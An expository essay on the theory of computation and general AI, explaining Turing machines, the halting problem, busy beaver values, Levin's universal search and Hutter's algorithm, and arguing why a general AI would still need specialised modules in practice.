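# Whether a general AI could solve every solvable problem, and why it would still need specialised modules

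## The claim, step by step, and the terms it uses

A general AI is an AI system that can take on problems in any domain, unlike a program that only plays chess or only predicts the shapes of proteins. One argument is that a sufficiently general AI could solve any solvable problem, given enough time. This argument is based on the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what a machine can work out by following rules, and how much time and memory that takes. A second argument is that the mathematics is correct but matters little in practice, because the time needed is usually impossibly long, and only knowledge of the particular domain can shorten it. If both arguments are right, a general AI would need specialised parts in practice, though not in principle.

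A machine that prints proofs illustrates both parts of the claim. A formal proof is a string of characters in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so it can be checked mechanically. Neil Immerman describes the procedure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004). The machine lists every string of one character, then every string of two, then of three, and so on. It tests whether each string is a proof and, if so, adds the last line to a list of theorems. Every provable statement eventually appears on the list, because its proof has a finite length and the machine reaches every length.

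The idea goes back to *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936), which has a neater version of it. Turing supposed that anyone constructing a proof makes a series of choices between two options, and wrote the choices as 0s and 1s. Adding a 1 at the front turns the series into a whole number in binary. For example, the choices 0, 1, 1 become 1011, which is eleven. Every proof then has a number, and the machine works through proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on.

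The search would take too long to be practical. There are just under 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible proofs of up to n bits. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) uses the same bound for a similar procedure. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text, which is very short for a formal proof, yet there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ strings up to that length. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 10²⁸³ seconds to test them all, while the universe is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

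### Problems, algorithms and machines

In the theory of computation, a problem is a class of questions, and each question is an instance of the problem. For example, "Is 91 a prime number?" is an instance of the problem of determining whether any given whole number is prime. A problem is solvable if some program gives the right answer to every instance after finitely many steps. Logicians also call such a problem "decidable" or "computable". Some problems are not solvable. The best known is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop on any given input. Turing proved that no machine can do this in every case.

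A problem is checkable if a machine can test a proposed answer, whether or not anyone knows how to find one. Proofs are checkable, and so are factorisations, because a machine can multiply the factors back together.

An algorithm is a recipe that a person or machine can follow without thinking. Logicians have an older name for it, "effective method", and Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), gives four conditions that such a method must meet. It must consist of finitely many exact instructions. It must produce the result in finitely many steps if carried out without error. A person must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil. And it must require no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

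Copeland's example is the truth-table test, which shows whether a formula of elementary logic is true whatever the truth of its parts. The method is to write out every combination of "true" and "false" for the variables and check the formula against each one. It always works, but each added variable doubles the number of rows, so a formula with five variables needs 32 rows and one with a hundred needs about 10³⁰. Copeland remarks that the test is unworkable in practice beyond a few variables.

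Turing wanted to define exactly what a person following an effective method can do. The question was about real people, since many thousands worked as "computers" in the 1930s. Turing reasoned that such a worker writes symbols on squared paper, and that a single long strip of squares would work as well as a page. The worker can use only finitely many different symbols, because an infinite stock would include some too alike to tell apart. The worker can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, and has only finitely many states of mind that affect the work.

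A Turing machine has those same features but doesn't need a person. It has a finite set of states, an unlimited tape divided into squares, and a head that scans one square at a time. A fixed table determines every move. The table can be written as a function, δ(q, σ) = (q′, σ′, d), which means that when the machine is in state q and scans the symbol σ, it writes σ′ in that square, shifts the head by d (one square left, one square right, or not at all) and enters state q′. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever, on alternate squares. In the first state it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it only moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it only moves right, then returns to the first state.

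Each machine so far does one job. Turing then showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. The table of any machine is a finite list of entries, and Turing gave rules for turning that list into one whole number. For the machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 the number has 47 digits and begins 3133253117. A universal machine U reads the number i of some other machine together with an input w, and then does whatever machine i would have done with w:

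U(i, w) = Mᵢ(w)

The number i is what we would now call a program. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory, which is why you don't need a second laptop to play chess. A real laptop falls short of this definition only because its memory is finite.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. It is not a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal notion. Turing conceded that the arguments for the thesis were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and the mathematician Emil Post called Church's version a "working hypothesis" in need of "continual verification".

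Even so, the evidence for the Church–Turing thesis is strong. Several mathematicians independently developed precise definitions of computability, some in terms of machines and others in terms of functions or substitution rules, and all the definitions picked out the same class of problems. Kurt Gödel found Church's proposal unsatisfactory but was persuaded after seeing Turing's analysis. According to Immerman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, mathematicians uniformly accept the thesis.

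Copeland cautions that the thesis of 1936 is about what a human being can calculate by rote. Later writers have given the same name to claims about physics, the efficiency of algorithms and the mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland calls some of these "at best very distant relatives" of the original. Someone can accept the thesis without accepting that a brain or a trained neural network is a Turing machine.

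### Running time and program length

These definitions don't limit how long a computation may take. "Finitely many steps" could mean ten or 10³⁰¹. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that philosophers should take the difference seriously. Aaronson writes that the work of Gödel and Turing may look like "just a warmup" to people who study the resources that computation requires.

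The running time of a program is the number of steps it takes, as a function of the size of its input. By convention this is the worst case, so a program runs in time T(n) if it finishes within T(n) steps on every input of length n. How fast T grows usually matters much more than the speed of the computer. Immerman compares running times of 17n and 2ⁿ. At a billion steps a second, the 17n program handles an input of size one billion in 17 seconds, while the 2ⁿ program takes about 40 trillion years on its worst input of size 100.

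Running time is a property of a program, and programs that solve the same problem can have different running times. Hutter's example is multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and a cleverer one takes a constant times n^2.81 steps. The constant is large, so the cleverer method is faster only for large tables.

Some problems still seem hard whichever program one uses. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, credits the computer scientist Alan Cobham with arguing in 1965 that difficulty can be as intrinsic to a function as uncomputability. A problem is feasible if people have enough time, memory and energy to solve it. Feasibility is a looser notion than solvability. What counts as feasible changes as hardware improves, though less than one might expect, because, as Immerman points out, people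 also expect faster computers to solve larger instances.

Program length is the number of bits needed to write a program down. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other. Length is separate from running time; for example, the program that lists all proofs is short but never finishes.

Each extra bit in a program's length doubles the number of possible strings, so a search that tries programs in order of length takes about twice as long to find it. The same is true of universal search, which tries all programs on a fixed schedule until one produces an answer that passes the check. A program of 100 typed characters is 800 bits long, and there are 2⁸⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰, strings of that length.

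### The seven steps

With these terms the whole argument fits into seven sentences.

1. One procedure solves every problem of a certain kind in finite time.
2. A sufficiently general AI can carry out that procedure.
3. So such an AI could solve all those problems, given enough time.
4. The time is usually far beyond what is available.
5. Knowledge of a domain cuts the time.
6. So a practical general AI will contain, build or call specialised modules.
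7. Such an AI would dominate human cognition.

Step 1 is mathematics. The words "of a certain kind" matter because different procedures cover different problems. The proof-lister handles statements that have a proof. Hutter's algorithm handles any problem with a formal specification and at least one program that provably solves it. In each case a theorem establishes what the procedure covers, and experiments on AI systems have no bearing on it.

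Step 2 is an engineering claim because it is about a built system, but much depends on what "general" means. Some definitions make the step nearly true by definition. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, "given sufficient time and information". *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program, which a system either has or lacks. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, took a similar view in a dispute with the AI researcher Yann LeCun in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Other definitions require speed or skill at particular tasks, and under those the step needs evidence about what a given system can do.

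Step 3 follows from the first two steps, so it is as secure as they are and has the same limits. The main limit, which *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives in a footnote, is that a general AI can solve only computable problems. Even infinite computing power would not let it solve the halting problem.

Step 4 moves the argument from what is possible to what is feasible with the resources available. Part of the step is mathematical, because one can prove how long a given procedure takes to run. What is "available" depends on hardware, energy and how long people are willing to wait. "Usually" is a claim about the problems people want solved, which no theorem about problems in general can settle.

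The central point of step 5 is also mathematical. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, state that better performance in machine learning requires assumptions about the class of problems at hand. Researchers call such assumptions an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner or a searcher try some answers before others. How much time a particular piece of knowledge saves on a particular problem has to be measured.

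Step 6 concerns engineering and rests on an unstated premise that the system has to deliver its answers with limited resources. A specialised module is a part of a system, learned or designed, that handles one class of problems using fewer resources than the rest of the system would. The three verbs in the step describe different designs. A system contains modules when, in an example from Goldfeder and colleagues, it routes each query to a subset of its parameters that has specialised in queries of that type. It builds them when it writes or trains a narrow solver for a recurring task. *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence* (2018) describes the purpose of general intelligence as finding some solution to a problem, and creating an efficient narrow one only if needed. A system calls modules when it hands the work to a separate program, such as a chess engine.

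Stuart Armstrong mentions two of these routes in his 2014 essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a network of specialists and a system that is very good at writing specific sub-programs, but he doubts that either is easy. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* adds that a general system would have to coordinate its narrow solvers by choosing among them and combining their results.

Step 7 is a forecast. "To dominate" here means to do at least as well as humans in every cognitive domain, at a stated cost. It does not mean wanting power, which is the sense LeCun had in mind when he said, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. The first six steps never mention human beings, so the forecast also needs a domain-by-domain comparison between what such a system could do at a given cost and what people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues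 show that someone can accept the earlier steps without accepting the forecast. They argue for specialisation and for composing specialised modules, and they expect AI to surpass people at many tasks, but they think it a mistake to ask for one system that masters the whole human range.

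## Which problems count as solvable, and what finite time promises

The first step of the argument covers only problems "of a certain kind", and the halting problem shows why it needs that limit. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes any program p and any input w and always works out correctly, in finite time, whether p would ever stop if it ran on w. A programmer could then use H as a component of another program, D, which does the following:

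1. D reads the text of a program p.
2. D uses H to work out whether p would stop if p's input were its own text.
3. If H's answer is that p would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H's answer is that p would run for ever, D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it stops only if H answered that it would run for ever, and it runs for ever only if H answered that it would stop. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

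The proof shows how to turn any candidate H into a program that H gets wrong. It doesn't depend on how fast H is, how much memory it uses or how clever its author was, so it applies to any AI system that runs as a program on a computer. It does not rule out a program that is right about nearly all the software people write.

Textbooks usually credit the result to Turing, but according to *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024), his own arguments concerned whether a machine will go on printing digits for ever, which is a strictly harder problem than the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958.

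### Problems that are solvable only when the answer is yes

Half of the halting problem is easy, because if a program stops, you can find that out by running it and waiting. If it is still running after a year, you have learned only that it doesn't stop within a year.

Logicians call a problem like this semi-decidable, meaning that some program eventually answers "yes" to every instance where "yes" is correct but may run forever on the others. Provability is semi-decidable too, since the machine that lists all proofs eventually confirms every provable statement but never rules out an unprovable one.

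A problem is solvable if one program can confirm every "yes" and another can confirm every "no". Running the two programs in alternate steps will eventually give the answer. For example, testing whether a number is prime is solvable, because you can check whether any smaller number above 1 divides it exactly. The halting problem is not solvable. Since running a program is enough to confirm that it halts, there can be no program that confirms every case in which a program runs for ever.

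Turing's problem of whether a program prints digits for ever is not even semi-decidable, and neither is its complement. Given any program p, a second program can simulate p and print a digit after each step, so that it prints for ever exactly when p never stops. A program that could confirm every "yes" to Turing's problem could therefore confirm every case where p never stops, which is impossible. A third program can simulate p without printing anything, then print digits for ever once p stops. It fails to print for ever exactly when p never stops, so no program can confirm every "no" either.

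Waiting long enough guarantees an answer to a solvable problem. For a semi-decidable problem, it guarantees an answer only if that answer is "yes", and nobody who is still waiting can tell whether the wait will end. For Turing's problem, no program can guarantee even the "yes" answers.

### The trouble with single questions

The phrase "any solvable problem" can mislead, because a problem can count as solvable even when nobody has any idea how to answer it. Solvability is a property of a class of questions, and a class can contain just one. If that one is a yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" solves it, so every individual yes-or-no question is solvable. Any finite list of questions is also solvable, because the program can be a table of the right answers.

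The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function connected with the prime numbers equals zero, is an example. The program that prints "yes" was a correct solution for 167 years, but nobody could show that it was. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that the answer is "yes", found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written as about 17 million lines of code for the proof-checking program Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after volunteers had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the Riemann hypothesis and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that also finished without errors.

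Solvability is a meaningful property only if the class of questions is infinite, so that no finite table can hold all the answers, or if the answer must come with something a machine can check.

Sometimes the right answer cannot be checked by proof from a given set of axioms. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a 748-state Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and stops only if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, and one of the two short programs gives that answer, but by a theorem of Gödel's nobody can prove it from ZF alone. By February 2026, a contributor called Legion had built a 493-state machine for which even a stronger set of axioms cannot prove whether it stops, according to the bbchallenge wiki's monthly research bulletin, *TMBR* (2026).

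### How long a finite wait can be

Even when a program is certain to stop, "finite" promises very little. The busy beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, measures how little. Take every Turing machine that has n states and uses two symbols, and start each one on a blank tape. There are only finitely many such machines. Some run for ever and the rest eventually stop. BB(n) is the number of steps taken by the one that runs longest before stopping. (Some writers use the same name for the largest number of 1s that a machine leaves on its tape.)

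The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for that many steps before stopping. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that no other five-state machine stops later, but a proof followed in 2024.

An online collaboration called bbchallenge produced the proof, which shows what people do when no general method exists. There are more than 16 trillion possible five-state machines. The collaboration cut these to 181,385,789 by leaving out redundant ones, then had to prove whether each remaining machine stops. Contributors wrote a series of programs that each recognise certain families of machines that never stop. These programs all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. Blanchard and colleagues report that one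 of the thirteen settles into a repeating loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified the whole result.

Nobody knows BB(6). The best lower bound comes from a six-state machine that a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025, and the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* gives its running time as roughly

10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1

The double arrow stands for a tower of powers. For example, 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰, a number with ten billion and one digits. The bound has to be worked out from the right. A tower about eight tens high gives a first number, a tower with that many tens gives a second, and a tower with the second number of tens gives the bound. In 1964 the best known bound was 436. Quanta Magazine (2025) pointed out that even the 2022 record, which is tiny compared with the current one, has more digits than the universe has atoms. Yet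 the complete instructions for mxdys's machine fit into 41 characters.

Finding the exact value of BB(6) would require settling every undecided six-state machine, of which 1,303 remained on 30 October 2026. AI systems have helped with many of the last ones, according to the bbchallenge wiki. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, whose behaviour depends on what happens when a simple arithmetic rule is applied repeatedly. The best-known puzzle of this type is the Collatz problem, where the rule is to halve even numbers, and to triple odd ones and add one. Probabilistic arguments suggest that Antihydra never stops, but they are not a proof.

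No computable function is an upper bound for BB(n). Suppose there were a computable function f with f(n) at least BB(n) for every n. Then you could find out whether an n-state machine ever stops on a blank tape by running it for f(n) steps. If it hadn't stopped by then, it never would. This would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, and therefore for all inputs, because extra states can make a machine write any given input on its tape before it starts. The halting problem is unsolvable, so no such f exists. A computable function also can't be an upper bound from some point onwards, because a table could correct its finitely many mistakes.

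The machine that lists proofs has the same difficulty. No computable function of a provable statement's length gives an upper bound on the length of its shortest proof. If one did, you could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every proof up to that bound, but Church and Turing each showed in 1936 that provability is not solvable.

Each solvable problem has a program that solves it and always stops, and you can compute how long that program takes on a given input by running it and counting the steps. But no single computable time limit holds for all solvable problems. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is the problem of whether a program with n characters, given its own text as input, stops within f(n) steps. This is solvable, because you can run the program for f(n) steps and see whether it stops. But the argument about D, with a step counter added,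 shows that for suitable f no method can be much faster than that in every case. "Given enough time" therefore means more time than any limit you could compute in advance for all solvable problems.

### What extra computing time cannot supply

All of this assumes that the problem is fully stated at the start and that only computation remains, which is not true of many tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task as an environment together with a measure of success, and lists five resources that an AI system can run out of: computation, memory, samples (the observations or attempts it gets to make), clock time, and calls to external tools. The "enough time" in the argument about universal machines means more steps of computation, usually with more memory, but not more samples, clock time, or calls to external tools.

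A problem is most clearly unsolvable when the data needed to solve it is missing. Suppose Alice encrypts a ten-letter message by shifting each letter of the alphabet by a separate random amount, and only the receiver has a record of the amounts. An eavesdropper's computer could try all 26¹⁰ possible keys, about 141 trillion, but it would produce every possible ten-letter string exactly once. Both "attack soon" and "retreat now" would be on the list, and the encrypted text contains no information that favours one over the other.

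A faster computer sometimes helps meet a real-world deadline. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes a week to compute, but a faster computer might finish it in an hour. Some waiting, however, involves no computation. Doctors who want to observe whether a treatment improves survival over five years have to wait five years, unless they find an earlier sign that predicts the outcome well enough.

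Search by trial and error also relies on errors doing no harm beyond wasting time. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, which a computer can list in a fraction of a second. But if a phone erases its contents after ten wrong attempts, blind guessing succeeds one time in a thousand and destroys the data the rest of the time. A doctor choosing a dose for one patient can't freely guess either, because a wrong dose could do lasting harm. One can practise on a simulation first, but its accuracy is limited by the data its builders had.

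Some tasks also lack a definite goal. A government that wants a fair tax system can't compute one until somebody decides what counts as fair. In Majumdar's framework, a task must have a measure of success, and any conversation needed to clarify the goal uses up part of the budget. An AI system could ask people what they want, which would reduce part of the difficulty to missing data, but if people disagree, someone still has to choose between their views.

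The claim that a general AI could solve certain problems given enough time is about questions that need only computation, so these cases don't contradict it. But they show that the claim covers less of what people want from AI than it might seem to. Computation can reduce the need for the other resources, for example by getting more out of the same data or picking more informative experiments, but it can't always remove that need.

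### Is a "universal problem solver" impossible or empty?

Majumdar argues that one common definition of general AI, as a system that can solve any problem, is "either mathematically impossible or conceptually empty". If the class of problems is unrestricted, it includes the halting problem, which no system can solve. If someone restricts the class until a universal solver becomes possible, Majumdar argues, the restriction supplies all the definition's content, and "universal problem solver" is just a new label for competence in a bounded domain.

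The impossibility follows from the proof about H and D. Whether the charge of emptiness is fair depends on which restriction one chooses.

The claim that a general AI could solve "any solvable problem" can be read in two ways. It could mean that the AI can run a program that solves the problem if somebody supplies one. Any laptop with enough memory can do that, so the claim is close to empty. It could also mean that the AI can find the right program itself, given only a description of the problem. On this reading the claim is false. "Does this particular machine ever stop?" is a solvable problem for each machine, since either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct. But an AI that could pick the correct program for every machine would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

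Checkable problems are another matter. The proof-lister's method works for all of them, because a machine can try every string until one passes the test that comes with the problem. (The algorithms of Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter are far more economical.)

This class includes factorisations, formal proofs, school timetables that satisfy a list of constraints, and six-state machines that stop after more than a million steps, so it is not a bounded domain in any ordinary sense. A person can set a problem without knowing how to find an answer, and the solver needs no knowledge of the subject. One procedure covers the whole class, which is a real mathematical result because no procedure does the same for solvable problems.

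For a checkable problem, the search finds an answer whenever there is one, but it may run for ever if there is none. For example, anyone can check a proposed whole-number solution to x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 by arithmetic, and in 2019 mathematicians found one in which each number has 17 digits. But in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can work out, for every polynomial equation, whether a whole-number solution exists. Solving every checkable problem can therefore only mean finding an answer whenever there is one. If answers have a known maximum length, as the factors of a number do, the search can try every candidate and so also establish that no answer exists.

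So the definition has some content for checkable problems, but Majumdar still has a point, because it captures far too little of what people mean by general AI. A program of a few lines that tries every string is a universal problem solver in this sense, and nobody would call it intelligent. Majumdar's own definition makes generality relative to a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each of them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. With any realistic budget, the program that tries every string almost always fails.

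The budget also weakens Majumdar's theorem that no program can examine the code of an AI system and always decide correctly whether the system is general in this sense. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which extends the result about halting to other questions about what programs do, rather than how they are written. No program can answer such a question correctly for all programs, unless the answer is the same for every program. But "all programs" includes those that run forever, and Majumdar considers only systems that stay within a fixed budget. If the budget limits the number of steps, a tester can run the system up to the limit on each task and see how well it does. For a finite list of tasks, this settles the question, at least in principle. The theorem might still hold for some infinite families of tasks, but it would need a different proof.

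## A single program that solves every checkable problem

The machine that lists all proofs searches among possible answers. Searching among programs that might print an answer can take much less computation, because a short program can print a very long answer. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 30 discs, the shortest solution has more than a billion moves. Nobody could find it by listing sequences of moves, but a program of a few lines can print it.

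The computer scientist Leonid Levin published a search of this kind in a two-page paper in 1973. Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought the idea too abstract and was more interested in another result in the same paper. Levin was in trouble with the Soviet authorities at the time, and friends advised him to publish everything he had before journals stopped accepting his work.

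### Levin's universal search

Universal search runs every program a little at a time and checks whatever each one prints. It needs a schedule for switching between programs because some never stop, and if it ran them one after another, it would get stuck on the first of these.

The simplest schedule, which Hutter takes from a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, gives program 1 every second step. Program 2 gets every second step of those left over, program 3 every second step of those still left over, and so on. The order is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3 and so on. Suppose the problem is to find a factor of 91 other than 1 and 91, and the list of programs begins like this:

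| Program | What it does | Steps at which it gets a turn | Turns by step 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loops for ever | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 26 |
| 2 | Prints 3 and stops | 2, 6, 10, 14, … | 13 |
| 3 | Tries 2, 3, 4 and so on, and prints the first that divides 91 | 4, 12, 20, 28, … | 7 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Nothing useful so far | 8, 16, 24, 32, … | 6 |

Program 1 goes once round its loop at every odd-numbered step. At step 2, program 2 prints 3. At step 4, program 3 tries 2, which doesn't divide 91. At step 6, the search uses program 2's turn to check the 3 and rejects it because it doesn't divide 91 either. Program 3 tries 3, 4, 5 and 6 at steps 12, 20, 28 and 36. At step 44 it tries 7, which divides 91, and prints it. The search checks the 7 at step 52 and stops.

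On its own, program 3 would have needed seven steps, including the check. In general, program k gets its j-th turn at step 2ᵏj − 2ᵏ⁻¹, so the search takes almost 2ᵏ times as long as program k would alone. However, the search works without anyone knowing in advance which program will solve the problem.

This schedule is hopeless for programs far down the list. If the list runs in order of length, a program of 100 bits comes somewhere around position 2¹⁰⁰ and gets one step in every 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Levin's search shares out the time by length instead. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, so a 10-bit program gets one step in 1,024. (Hutter points out that a search by length is itself a program somewhere on the list. The simple schedule therefore runs it too, and is slower only by a fixed factor, though a very large one.)

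The shares must not add up to more than 1. If "0" and "1" were both programs, they would each get half the time and leave none for any longer program. The programs must therefore be written in a code where no program is the beginning of another. If "0" is a program, every other program must start with 1. The shares then add up to at most 1, by a theorem called Kraft's inequality.

Now take any program p that solves the problem, and let l be its length. It gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of all the steps. If p and the check on its output need t steps between them, they have had those t steps by the time the search as a whole has taken 2ˡ × t. The search stops then, unless another program has already ended it. So for every p that solves the problem,

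time of universal search ≤ 2ˡ × (running time of p + time to check its output)

A real computer can't run infinitely many programs side by side. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that works in rounds, with budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on. In a round with budget T, each program of length l runs from its beginning for T × 2⁻ˡ steps, provided that is at least one step. The round takes at most T steps, and all the rounds so far take fewer than 2T. Program p succeeds in the first round whose budget reaches 2ˡ × t. That budget is less than twice 2ˡ × t, so the whole search takes less than four times the bound above.

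Suppose the best solver for some problem is 100 bits long, about a dozen typed characters, and needs a million steps, including the check. A computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second would run it in a trillionth of a second. Universal search needs up to 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁶ steps, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, which would take the same computer 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. The search would take up to 13 days if the solver were 60 bits long, and up to about 40 trillion years if it were 110 bits long.

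A solver's running time affects the search much less than its length does. Making the solver take a thousand times as many steps lengthens the search about as much as making it ten bits longer. Levin combines the two in one measure, the length of a program plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. The solver in the example is 100 bits long and takes a million steps, or roughly 2²⁰, so it scores about 120 and universal search takes about 2¹²⁰ steps.

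The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the instance, so it is the same whether the number to factor has ten digits or ten thousand. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and by that standard no algorithm is faster than universal search on a checkable problem. The blog post *Universal Search* (2003) points out that anyone can write down a factoring algorithm that is within a constant factor of the best possible one, although nobody knows what the best one is. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve. If the answer is yes, universal search is already a quick method, up to its constant factor, for every instance that has a solution.

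### Whether the factor has to be so large

Levin is not convinced that the constants in optimal search must be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so people must have some fairly efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. He leaves open whether every algorithm for the hardest search problems can be made ten times faster on infinitely many instances.

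Part of the constant comes from the programming language, because each bit the language wastes doubles the search time. According to *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025), Levin once designed a language for which he thought the waste, compared with other natural choices, might not exceed several tens of bits, but it seems nobody ever used it. Even 30 wasted bits would make a search about a billion times slower. A good language can remove this waste, but the search time would still depend on the length of the solution itself.

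*The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) proves that some searches can't avoid a slowdown of this size. It considers methods whose only information about a program is its score, meaning how much of the desired output the program reproduces. These include Levin's search and methods that imitate evolution. One example is a family of programs with k unknown settings, each with two possible values, where every combination except the right one scores zero, as with a combination lock. Any search by score needs about 2ᵏ⁻¹ attempts on average. Under certain conditions, the paper's general lower bound for the worst case comes close to Levin's factor of 2ˡ.

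But in the same example, someone who looks at the desired output instead of the scores can work out all k settings with a few arithmetic operations each. The exponential running time comes from searching blindly, and Levin's question about people concerns guesses that aren't blind.

### Hutter's algorithm

Universal search needs a quick way to check answers, which many problems don't have. Hutter's example is multiplying two square tables of numbers. As far as he knew in 2002, checking a proposed product took about as long as computing it, and universal search would have to check an enormous number of proposals. Hutter's algorithm looks for a proof that a program always gives the right output, instead of checking the outputs themselves.

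It starts from a formal specification of the problem, which can be any correct program, however slow. Given an input x, three processes run side by side:

- Process A gets 10 per cent of the time and goes through all possible proofs in order. Some of them prove that a program p always gives the same answer as the specification and that its running time never exceeds some function tₚ. Whenever A comes to one of these, it adds p and tₚ to a list.
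- Process B also gets 10 per cent. It computes tₚ(x) for the entries on the list, with more time for shorter entries, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far.
- Process C gets 80 per cent. It runs the program that currently has the lowest bound for 1 step, then starts again with a limit of 2 steps, then 4, then 8, switching programs whenever B has found a better one. As soon as a program finishes, C prints the answer and everything stops.

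Hutter proved that for every program p with such a proof,

total time ≤ 5·tₚ(x) + dₚ·time(tₚ(x)) + cₚ

where time(tₚ(x)) is how long it takes to compute the bound tₚ(x). The 5 comes from process C. Starting again with doubled limits can cost up to four times tₚ(x) steps, and because C has only 80 per cent of the computer, four becomes five.

The other two terms account for the time spent searching. If the proof about p has l bits, process A may have to check almost 2ˡ⁺¹ strings before finding it, and each check takes time proportional to l² at most. So cₚ is about 40 × 2ˡ⁺¹ times the duration of one check. (The 40 is a factor of 10 for A's small share of the time, multiplied by 4 for delays in process C.) Process B divides its time as Levin's search does, so dₚ is 40 × 2ᵐ, where m is the combined length of p and tₚ. For a proof of 1,000 bits, cₚ is more than 8 × 10³⁰² steps even if each check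 takes a single step.

Neither constant depends on x, so the first term outweighs the others for large enough inputs, provided that tₚ(x) is quick to compute. Suppose the specification is the schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. Process A will eventually find the cleverer method, which takes c·n^2.81 steps, without any hint that it exists. For large enough tables, Hutter's algorithm will then need little more than 5c·n^2.81 steps. No method taking about n² log n steps was known when Hutter wrote, but if a provable one exists, the algorithm is also within about a factor of five of it for large enough tables.

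Hutter calls his bounds for cₚ and dₚ "tremendous". He notes that cₚ is added to the running time only once if the same problem keeps coming up, because process A can carry on from where it stopped. Chedid proposes a variant and, by assuming that the search ends within tₚ(x) steps, derives a running time without cₚ: tₚ(x) multiplied by roughly the square of the proof's length. The assumption fails on any input that p solves in fewer than 2ˡ steps, where l is the proof's length in bits, because the variant doesn't check the proof until its budget has reached 2ˡ. On those inputs, the running time is still exponential in l.

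### What Hutter's theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, as Hutter says. It also leaves out programs that work but have no proof of correctness. A good factoring heuristic might be one of these, and *Universal Search* points out that Levin's search would use it anyway, because that search only has to check the factors. If a program is provably correct but has no time bound that is quick to compute, Hutter's algorithm still works, but the factor of 5 grows to 5 + dₚ.

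The restriction to provable programs is unavoidable because some problems have no fastest program, as Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem showed in 1967. For any program that solves such a problem, there is another that is, say, a thousand times faster on all but finitely many inputs, then another a thousand times faster than that, and so on without end.

Blum's theorem is consistent with Hutter's result. Hutter's algorithm solves the problem, so by Blum's theorem some program q is a thousand times faster on nearly all inputs. But on large inputs Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower than any program with a suitable proof and a quickly computable time bound, so q must lack one or the other. Blum's theorem guarantees that faster programs exist, but it gives no general method of finding them and proving them correct.

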